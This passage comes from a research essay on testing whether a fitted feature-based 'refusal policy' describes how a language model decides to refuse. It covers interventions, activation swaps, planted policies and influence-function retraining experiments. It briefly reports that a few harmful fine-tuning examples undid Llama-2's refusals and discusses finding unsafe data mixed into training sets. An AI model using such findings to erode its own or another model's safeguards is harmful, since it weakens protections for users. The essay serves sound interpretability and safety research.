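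Fine-tuning also makes the data less familiar to the autoencoder, which the researchers trained beforehand and kept fixed. The rule therefore can't include a feature that appears during fine-tuning. This probably matters little for one small gradient step, but it could matter a lot over a whole fine-tuning run, which is what a developer would want to predict.

### What a surrogate can support

Habibi and colleagues call the rule a "low-capacity surrogate" that shows the direction of relationships between features and refusal, not the model's complete decision boundary. They also say that their attributions are to the policy, not the full model. But elsewhere in the paper they write that the features' coefficients "encode how the model weighs them when choosing whether to refuse". The evidence supports their more cautious description, but not the claim that the model works by the rule.

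Even with this cautious wording, a researcher can say that a training pair moved the best-fitting 75-feature rule by a certain amount on a stated set of prompts. Researchers measure the change in the probability of "I can't" after a training step by running the updated model, so the result doesn't depend on the rule being right. If that measurement is sound, it can show that one pair makes the phrase more likely than another does, and on which prompts. The features whose weights move most can also suggest what a reviewer should look at in a training pair, if the reviewer checks the suggestion against the pair itself.

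Because the intercept is missing, even the claim about direction is unreliable for features without independent evidence. A weight of −2.58 for systemic harm is a reason to check the refusal rate on prompts that activate the feature. The weight alone does not establish that the model refuses these prompts less often than others, much less that the feature causes the model to answer.

Hoffman considered a mathematical model an adequate description of a judgement process if it predicted the judgements well, and did not require it to resemble anything inside the judge. That standard suits someone who wants to forecast ratings, but a developer who edits training data wants to know what the language model will do after its parameters change. A rule that only summarises present behaviour may then stop working. To be useful to the developer, the rule would need to keep predicting refusals when someone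 changes the features inside the network or trains the model on different data.

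## Which tests would show that the model uses the policy?

A policy that the model uses and a policy that merely fits its outputs can make the same predictions on familiar prompts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to create situations where their predictions differ. The researcher can change a feature inside the network, swap internal states between prompts, try unfamiliar kinds of prompts, or train a known policy into a model and check whether the method recovers it.

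### Changing one feature

A feature's weight can be read as a prediction about the effect of changing that feature. If the weight is w and the activation rises by δ while the other features stay the same, the log-probability of "I can't" should rise by w × δ.

For a request to write a story about people with a genetic mutation, Habibi and colleagues list the main activations and weights. These are enough to calculate what the policy predicts when a researcher sets one feature to zero. The policy predicts a refusal when the score is above −27.95.

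| Feature set to zero | Activation | Weight | Predicted score | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −31.1 | Answer |
| Stereotyping protected groups | 1.94 | −1.52 | −28.1 | Answer |
| Systemic harm and discrimination | 2.33 | −2.58 | −25.1 | Refusal |
| Manipulative abuse and grooming | 5.00 | −1.30 | −24.6 | Refusal |

The weight in the third row implies that removing the signal for discrimination would make the model refuse a discriminatory request. Few people would expect that, so a refusal would be strong evidence that the weight reflects what the feature does. If the model still answered, the weight would probably reflect only a correlation.

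To run the test, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at layer 10, lets the rest of the network run, and measures the log-probability again. Feature directions overlap, so this also changes the autoencoder's readings of other features, and the researcher should calculate the predicted shift from new readings of all 75. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a rise of 6 is possible only if it started at −6 or lower. Before running the test, the researcher would have to settle the conflict between the two sets of published log-probabilities.

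Repeating this for many features and prompts gives pairs of predicted and measured shifts. The policy passes if the two are close, and closer than they would be with the weights shuffled among the features. It fails if large predicted shifts do not appear or go the wrong way. If the directions are right but the sizes are wrong, the policy shows which features favour refusal but not how much they matter.

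Habibi and colleagues intervened on activations only when choosing the layer, and only along a single refusal direction. They report no such test of the 75 weights. Their result shows that layer 10 affects refusal, but many different sets of weights are compatible with that. The same runs could have partly tested the weights. The researchers added the refusal direction with a strength of 6, which changes the 75 features by amounts that can be calculated from the autoencoder. The policy therefore predicts a new score for each of the 16 harmless test prompts, and the model refused 15 of them. If the policy predicted only a few refusals, its weights would be wrong.

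The best evidence about individual features comes from interventions by Yeo and colleagues on refusal and by Vetter and colleagues on misalignment. Single features can control behaviour, but in the misalignment experiments, how much a feature shifted during fine-tuning was a poor predictor of whether it controlled behaviour.

An intervention may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, where its response is weak evidence of how it normally works. Setting the feature only to values it takes on real prompts reduces this risk. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the network may use the concept even if the autoencoder's feature captures it badly.

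### Swapping internal states

Swaps partly answer the objection about artificial states, because the network produced every inserted value on a real prompt. The method belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a more complicated system. The researcher runs the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, replaces some of the base prompt's activations with the matching ones from the source, and lets the network finish. They then make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory and measures how well an algorithm approximates a network by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

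The three rules for weapons and violence made the same decisions on four ordinary requests, but swaps can tell them apart. As before, a score above 5 means refusal.

| Swap | Weapons | Violence | 2 × weapons | 2 × violence | 5 × weapons − 3 × violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 with the weapons value from request 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 8.0, refuse | 2.2, answer | 16.7, refuse |
| Request 3 with the violence value from request 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 6.0, refuse | 7.8, refuse | 3.3, answer |

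The three rules each predict a different pair of decisions, so two swaps rule out at least two of them. The refusal policy passes this kind of test if the model's decisions match the policy's predictions after many swaps. It fails if the decisions follow some other rule, or if swapping the features has no effect.

For the refusal policy, the autoencoder already determines where each feature is. With other algorithms, the researcher has to find where the network stores each variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use distributed alignment search, which learns a set of perpendicular directions Q and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

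r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The first term keeps the part of the base prompt's activations that lies outside the chosen directions, and the second inserts the source prompt's activations along those directions. The search adjusts Q until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The researcher then tests Q on new pairs of prompts.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper amount, and answers yes if both are true. A swap might take the "below the upper amount" value from a prompt whose item costs too much and insert it into a prompt with a suitable price. The model should then switch from yes to no. Tasks with short, explicit algorithms like this one provide the best existing examples of swap tests. Refusal has no agreed algorithm to start from,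 so the fitted policy would be only a first guess.

### When almost any algorithm fits

The search for Q can succeed even if the model doesn't use Q. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm for its task.

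The proof relies mainly on two properties of the network. The activations at each layer identify the input exactly, and for any output there are activations that produce it. A flexible enough mapping can therefore recover the information it needs from the swapped state and change that state to one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The perfect match is then due to the mapping rather than to the network's own computation.

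Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. They trained mappings for the name task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with models of every size. With a non-linear mapping, even models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible mapping had nearly perfect accuracy at every step, including before training began.

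A common reply is to allow only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does. In the same experiment, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model. Researchers disagree, too, about whether networks represent concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a defence of the approach, cites clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but adds that nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

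A second reply is to test the mapping on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The proof guarantees that a perfect mapping exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn one that works on other inputs.

The refusal policy has an advantage here because its mapping is fixed in advance. Habibi and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, without labels for which prompts the model refused, and did not adjust it to make swaps succeed. The mapping is therefore unlikely to make swaps succeed by itself. Selecting the 75 features and fitting the weights did involve choices, but a tester can freeze both before running the swaps.

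*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity alone does not solve the problem, because a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and one that steers outputs. In its thought experiment, a model correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Someone then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour.

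A swap can still make gender appear to control the verb. For example, suppose the value along the direction for grammatical number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the disconnected neuron's value is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". The mapping treats a single direction, halfway between the number direction and the neuron's direction, as the gender feature.

| State | Disconnected gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
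|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the man | −2 | −1 | is |
| Sentence about the woman | +2 | −1 | is |
| Sentence about the man, after swapping the halfway direction | 0 | +1 | are |

The swap moves the state equally along both directions, so a difference in gender becomes a change in number. The test then suggests that the model makes verbs agree with gender, which it never does. The paper calls this a parasite feature and reports finding such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that passing a swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

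Defenders of the method answered an earlier, similar criticism by arguing that intervening with normally dormant directions is not inherently wrong. That argument is weaker against parasite features, because the model ordinarily uses the steering direction, and the error is linking that direction to an unrelated concept.

A refusal feature could have the same defect. Its activation might separate discriminatory requests from others, while its direction pushes the model towards compliance for unrelated reasons. The researcher can check for this by running the same test on a deliberately false policy, such as one in which a feature for email logistics decides refusal, and on a network with random weights. If the false policy passes as easily as the fitted one, passing the test is very weak evidence that the model uses the fitted policy.

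### Predicting unfamiliar inputs

If the model uses a policy, that policy should still predict the model's decisions when the prompts change in ways that don't matter to the decision. To check this, the tester freezes the weights and the threshold, collects kinds of prompt that played no part in the fitting, and records the predictions before running the model. The policy passes if it keeps most of its lead over simple guessing, and fails if its accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below.

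Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict whether a model's answers will be right. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price task, the name task, factual recall and multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict its correctness first on prompts like those they had used to find the mechanism, and then on prompts with changes such as a different currency, typing errors, names from another language, rephrased questions or distracting text. Most of these changes lowered the model's accuracy. Rephrasing the name task, for example, cut it from 98% to 71%.

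Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value of the algorithm's key variable from the new prompt and inserts it into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, so the method predicts a correct answer. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires several extra runs for each prompt.

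The other methods in the table use the model's confidence in its output, a classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt, or the same kind of classifier trained on the activations that hold the causal variable. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Method | Price task, familiar prompts | Price task, different currency | Name task, familiar prompts | Name task, different language |
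|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Classifier on the causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both classifiers did better than counterfactual simulation on the familiar price prompts. When the prompts used a different currency, the classifiers lost most of their advantage over chance, while the simulation's performance hardly changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of changed prompt, and the paper reports an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods.

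The gains were smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On an instruction-following task, which is probably closer to refusal than the other tasks, the simulation scored 0.860 on longer prompts, lower than the model's confidence in its answer, which scored 0.931. On rephrased prompts, the simulation scored slightly higher, at 0.772 against 0.739.

These experiments start with a mechanism and show that it predicts well on new inputs. A test of the refusal policy has to go from good predictions to a mechanism, which is a weaker inference. On factual recall with changed examples in the prompt, a classifier trained only on activations outside the causal variable still scored 0.837, compared with 0.931 for the simulation. A rule based on things the model does not use can therefore still predict well after some changes to the prompt. Testing on several very different kinds of new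 prompt would make this less likely. A test could also wrongly reject a policy that correctly describes the model's decisions in English, because the policy might fail in a new language where the model decides differently.

Huang and colleagues also compared this test with swapping. Features with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions of whether the model was right, but the relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 1. Some activations in early layers did very well on swaps but badly on prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. Using both tests therefore gives more information than using either alone.

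### Recovering a planted policy

The true policy is unknown in all of these tests. A researcher can avoid that by training a chosen policy into a model and checking whether the method finds it.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented decision-makers. Each decision-maker faced a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data contained 50 choices per decision-maker, or 5,000 in total, but not the weights.

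They then gave each model 50 new choices per decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the planted weights were random, a model could not guess them from common sense, and it was as likely to have learned to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

This is good evidence that regression can recover a weighted sum from a language model's choices. The remaining error could come from the fine-tuning, if the models learned slightly different weights, or from the regression, which had only 50 choices for each set of five weights. The correlations can't separate these. The regression was also given the right five inputs and the right kind of formula, and neither is guaranteed for the refusal policy. Because the regression used only the model's choices, it does not show that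 the network calculates a weighted sum internally.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, without letting them see their earlier choices. The reports correlated with the weights fitted to the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations with the same weights were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on correct reports for half the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not planted also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

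Such reports give a second estimate of the weights, with a different source of error, as Hoffman's judges did when they divided 100 points among the pieces of information. The reports do not show that a model examines its own processing. Plunkett and colleagues say the fine-tuning may have taught the models both to use the weights and to describe them.

To run this test on refusal, a researcher would take copies of the Llama model that Habibi and colleagues studied, fine-tune them to refuse according to a known rule, and then fit the policy without looking at that rule. The planted features should overlap, as violence and weapons do, because overlap makes the real weights hard to determine. Some copies should learn a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as "refuse only if both features are strong". A good method would show that its policy fits those copies badly when the researcher changes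 the features. If it produces a confident set of weights for every copy, it cannot distinguish models that use a weighted sum from models that only appear to.

A planted policy may be much simpler than a natural one, and fine-tuning may add it as a thin layer over existing abilities, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Recovering a planted policy therefore shows that a method can work, but not that it worked on the refusals the model learned from its original training.

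### A protocol for refusal

None of the studies described here includes all four tests of one policy. For refusal, a researcher would first remeasure the log-probabilities and refit the rule with an intercept. They would then publish the weights, the method for choosing prompts and the pass marks before intervening on the model. Otherwise they could easily choose a standard afterwards that the policy happens to meet.

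The next step is to look for a rival policy that predicts about as well without the original's ten most heavily weighted features. The researcher drops those ten, lets the regression choose ten replacements from the 12,213 autoencoder features that the policy ignores, and keeps the new policy if its accuracy on held-out prompts is within one percentage point of the original's. A gap that small could easily be chance, because with a fifth of the 5,326 harmful prompts held out, the standard error of a 67% accuracy is about 1.4 points. If a thorough search finds no rival that comes close, that is evidence that the ten features carry information the others lack, though the model might still not use it.

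The pass marks below are proposals, and other values would be reasonable if the researcher fixed them in advance.

| Test | What the researcher does | Pass mark for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rules | Runs the whole procedure on ten fine-tuned copies with known weighted rules | Recovered weights correlate with the planted ones at 0.8 or more, and the true rule beats a rival of equal accuracy in at least nine copies |
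| Feature changes | Changes each of the policy's ten disputed features, and each of the rival's ten, on 200 prompts | The average shift has the predicted direction for at least nine of the policy's ten features, with at least half the predicted size overall. The rival's ten produce less than a quarter of the shift the rival predicts |
| Swaps | Swaps all 20 disputed features in 200 pairs of prompts for which the two rules predict different decisions | The policy is right on at least 120 pairs |
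| Unfamiliar prompts | Tests three new kinds of harmful prompt, with 1,000 of each, half of them refused | Accuracy is at least 57% on all three kinds, and higher than the rival's |

The planted rules come first because they test the procedure. If it cannot detect a rule that the researcher planted, its results on the model's natural refusals are weak evidence, and the researcher should fix the procedure before going further.

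The pass marks for feature changes and swaps are hard to reach by luck. A policy that guessed directions at random would get at least nine out of ten right about 1% of the time. In the swap test, the two rules disagree on every pair, so exactly one is right each time. If both were equally likely to be right, the policy would reach 120 out of 200 about 0.3% of the time, provided that the pairs share no prompts. A much higher mark would be unfair because the policy predicts only about two thirds of ordinary decisions correctly, so it could fail while still describing part of the mechanism. On familiar, balanced prompts, the policy was right 63.9% of the time, about 14 points better than guessing. The 57% mark for unfamiliar prompts requires about half that lead.

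If only the policy's features shift refusal in the predicted way, the researcher has good reason to think the model uses something like the policy on these prompts. If only the rival's features do, the researcher should drop the policy, however well it fitted. If both sets matter, each rule has captured part of the decision, and neither set of weights can be read as the model's own. If neither matters, both rules only predict refusals. The fitted policy might still be useful for forecasting them, especially if it also predicted well on unfamiliar prompts, but tracing training data to its weights would explain changes in the regression, not in how the model decides.

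The feature changes and swaps need about 5,000 model runs, while scoring the 200 training pairs needs at least a million. Planting rules in ten copies of the model and labelling replies to the new prompts would add to the work of testing. Even so, a researcher could check the ten most important weights with a small fraction of the compute needed to trace training data to them.

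## What can retraining on edited data settle?

Even if a model uses a fitted policy, the scores that trace training data to that policy could be wrong. Researchers check attribution scores by editing the training data, retraining the model and measuring what changes. If removing the highest-scoring examples changes a behaviour more than removing the same number of random examples, those examples mattered. But this doesn't show why they mattered, so it doesn't settle whether the attribution target was the right one.

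Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, including worked examples, lines of code and single facts such as "412 + 6 = 418". They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. They then continued training the larger model from a point where it had just begun to solve these problems, leaving out one format. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems. When they left out the same amount of randomly chosen data instead, it solved 148.

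The worked examples mattered, but they shared the format of the test problems. Without them, the model may have failed to learn the arithmetic, or it may have learned the arithmetic but not how to answer in that format. A target that measured arithmetic and one that measured format would probably both rank these examples high and pass the retraining test.

### Why the wrong target can pass

A target only has to correlate with the behaviour to do better than random removal. Suppose the true effects of the training examples are normally distributed with mean zero, and a target's scores correlate with those effects at 0.4. The 10% of examples with the highest scores then have an average effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random choice.

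This seems to happen in practice. All four rankings that Kowal and colleagues tested lowered misalignment in many settings, although the rankings often agreed only moderately. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiments, a probe, a gradient method and a language-model judge all reduced harmful replies. The judge read only the text of the training responses, not the trained model's activations, so its success can't be evidence about what happens inside the model. The probe's success on the same test is therefore only weak evidence of that. Xiao and Aranguri's steering experiment, which added the probe to the activations, is better evidence.

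Comparing effect sizes doesn't fully solve the problem, because one ranking can beat another either by having a better target or by estimating a worse target more accurately.

### How reliable the scores are

A failed retraining test is also ambiguous, since the target may be right and the estimate of it poor. Early evidence on language models was discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. For harmful replies, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the harmful ones.

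With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time for Llama-2. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from picking at random. One method traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper. Choosing the training example with the most similar internal activations gave the right answer 97.7% of the time.

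The comparison favours similarity, because the harmful examples resembled each other and were defined as the correct answers. Li and colleagues tested only fast approximations, not EK-FAC. They attribute the poor results to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether training had converged and, most fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. The last objection is weaker when the target measures the behaviour itself instead of the loss on a single reply.

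Finding harmful data is harder when harmless data looks like it. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones. Attribution methods did substantially worse in a stricter version that added examples of the assistant responding safely to toxic requests. In some applications, classifiers that do no attribution matched or beat the attribution methods. Refusal training data poses the same difficulty, since a harmful request followed by a refusal shares much of its text with the same request followed by compliance.

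Newer methods avoid many of the approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact influence function by differentiating the target backwards through every step of the training run. A researcher can then predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their influence scores and reversing the sign.

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove many random subsets of the data, retrain after each removal, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is chance. Jiao and colleagues point out that LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, so it is feasible only for small models.

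*MAGIC* predicts the effect of removals almost perfectly on this measure, but each prediction needs its own backward pass through training, which takes about as much compute as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can measure any weighted sum of targets, so the method chooses a few informative sums and estimates the rest. On a language model with 92 million parameters, it beat the existing alternatives that used the same number of passes.

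The same fact would help with policy attribution. The influence score of Habibi and colleagues is a fixed weighted sum of the changes in 75 policy weights, so one pass could score every training pair, whereas tracing each weight separately would take 75 passes. One more pass would score the pairs for an attention head, which makes near-exact scores for both kinds of target feasible on a small model.

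### Long runs and different seeds

Exact scores can still fail when the training run is long. In the 86-million-parameter arithmetic model, the numbers in the backward pass grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was 0.17 to 0.22, which was not reliably better than chance.

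Short stretches of training gave much better results. In the larger model, the LDS was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows, and at least 0.99 in three of them. In the smaller model, 400-step windows had an LDS of −0.08, though those runs also used smaller batches. A simpler estimate, which multiplies gradients at a single checkpoint, scored near zero on the same tests. Habibi and colleagues use a similar estimate, based on a single simulated step. Their fine-tuning run took only about 38 steps, so the error may be smaller, but they acknowledge that their method may miss effects that build up over many steps.

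Scores also depend on the training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was hardly more likely than others to help in another. A claim like "this example made the model refuse" may therefore be true of one run but not of another on the same data.

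Patterns across whole formats did carry over. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Their average score was close to zero, yet removing all the worked examples stopped the model from learning the task. Adding up individual scores can therefore badly underestimate the effect of removing a group.

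Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their rankings for induction heads were highly consistent across random seeds. They describe this as a check on randomness in the attribution pipeline, so it probably doesn't show that separately trained models would produce the same rankings. The consistency may also depend on the choice of induction heads as the target, since repetitive text should help them in almost any run.

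### Controls

Some simple explanations can account for a change after retraining, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation that it tests | Use in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of equal size | Removing any data has this effect | Chen and colleagues, Xiao and Aranguri, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used it |
| Equal class balance and number of training steps | The mixture of data or the length of training caused the change | Chen and colleagues matched domain and repeated phrases in one insertion test. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues matched steps but not always the mixture |
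| Several seeds | The result is an accident of one run | Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used three per edit |
| Separate evaluation prompts | The scores work only on the prompts that produced them | Xiao and Aranguri tested on 120 prompts from real users, separate from the 150 behind the probe |

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining comparison lacked all four. Kowal and colleagues chose the test texts for their gradient methods from the replies they used to evaluate the trait, so their evaluation was not fully separate either.

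Class balance is the easiest control to overlook. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, all of them web text, and the model solved 15 more problems than after random removal. But this also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57.1%, so the model may have improved only because it saw proportionally more arithmetic. The refusal study has the same weakness, because its reviewers removed only refusals.

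### An experiment to separate the two targets

To find out whether a behaviour depends on a circuit's strength or on how the model uses the circuit, a researcher needs training examples on which the two targets disagree. In the case of refusal, the circuit target could be the strength of a component that detects harmful requests. The policy target could be the weight that the fitted rule, with an intercept added, gives to that component's output. The researcher scores a pool of fine-tuning pairs on both targets and picks two sets:

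- Set C has high circuit scores and policy scores near zero.
- Set P has high policy scores and circuit scores near zero.

Pairs with strongly negative scores would not work as the low end, because removing them would strengthen the target that is supposed to stay the same.

The sets may be small. Suppose the pool has 10,000 pairs, both scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and "near zero" means within a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores correlate at 0.4, about 160 pairs are in the top tenth on one target and near zero on the other. At 0.9, only about five are, which would make the experiment impossible, but the choice of target would then also make little difference to the ranking. Sets of 160 could be large enough to matter, since 20 harmful examples among 250 undid Llama-2's refusals in Li and colleagues' experiment.

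Each set needs its own random set with the same number of pairs, the same balance of refusals and helpful answers, and similar lengths. Including the unedited data, this makes five versions of the training set. Using five seeds for each version would take 25 fine-tuning runs, all with the same number of steps. After each run, the researcher measures the detector's strength, refits the rule, and counts refusals in full replies to prompts not used in the scoring.

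| Pairs removed | Prediction if the detector's strength determines refusal | Prediction if refusal depends on how the model uses the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Set C | Weaker detector, fewer refusals | Weaker detector, same refusals |
| Set P | Same detector, same refusals | Same detector, fewer refusals |

All of these changes are relative to the matched random set. If both removals reduce refusals, each target captures part of the cause and neither is enough alone. If neither reduces them, the researcher should check whether removing set C weakened the detector and whether removing set P lowered the refitted weight. If neither change occurred, the scores were wrong and the experiment cannot support either view. If both occurred but the model kept refusing, another component may be able to sustain the behaviour.

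A result in the right-hand column would show that the detector alone was the wrong circuit to trace. The researcher could then add the read-out to the circuit target and repeat the experiment.

Chen and colleagues came closest to this design. They measured both the induction heads and in-context learning after the same edits, but they selected all the edited data using the circuit's ranking. Without a set selected using a different target, the experiment could not show which target predicts the behaviour better.

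A set of pairs chosen from one run may have no effect in a run with a different seed, even if the target is right. The researcher should therefore retrain first with the original seed, to test the scores, and then with new seeds, to test whether the conclusion extends beyond one run. If scores from separate runs don't correlate, the sets should consist of whole kinds of pairs, such as refusals of requests about fraud, because patterns at that level are more likely to carry over.

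### Predict, train and refit

Policy attribution also makes a prediction that researchers can check directly. For each training pair, it estimates ΔW, the change in each of the rule's 75 weights. The check has four steps:

1. Fit the rule to the original model, and keep the prompts, features and penalty fixed from then on.
2. Add up the estimated ΔW for all the pairs in a training set, counting a pair again each time the model sees it and scaling for the learning rate and batch size.
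3. Train the model on that set.
4. Run the trained model on the same prompts, refit the rule, and subtract the old weights from the new ones.

The correlation between the predicted and actual changes shows whether the right weights moved, and their ratio shows whether they moved by the right amount. A high correlation on one training set is not enough. In the refusal study, all 200 pairs pushed the weight for characterising religious and ethnic groups in the same direction, so a prediction that ignored the differences between pairs could also do well. A better test is to predict how the weights differ between models trained on two different sets. Habibi and colleagues already have suitable models, fine-tuned with and without the 34 pairs that the reviewers removed. The predicted difference is the sum of ΔW over those 34 pairs, adjusted for the different number of steps. Refitting the rule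 to both models would test this prediction without further training.

The prediction should get worse as training continues. In the earlier example with one feature and three prompts, the estimated change in the weight was 0.39 and refitting gave 0.38. If training changed the activations and log-probabilities five times as much, the estimate would be 1.95, but refitting would give 1.63. Researchers could compare the estimated and refitted changes after one step, after ten and at the end of training. If the prediction is good after one step and poor after 38, the method may still work with scores recomputed at intervals. If it is poor after one step, the problem is in the estimate itself, perhaps because it leaves out features that the step switches on.

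Some disagreement will come from noise in the fit. The researcher can measure this noise by refitting the rule several times on resampled prompts, and can ignore any predicted change smaller than the resulting spread in the weights.

The same runs should also record how often the model refuses new prompts. If the weights move as predicted but the refusals don't follow the refitted rule, the scores are a poor guide to choosing training data.
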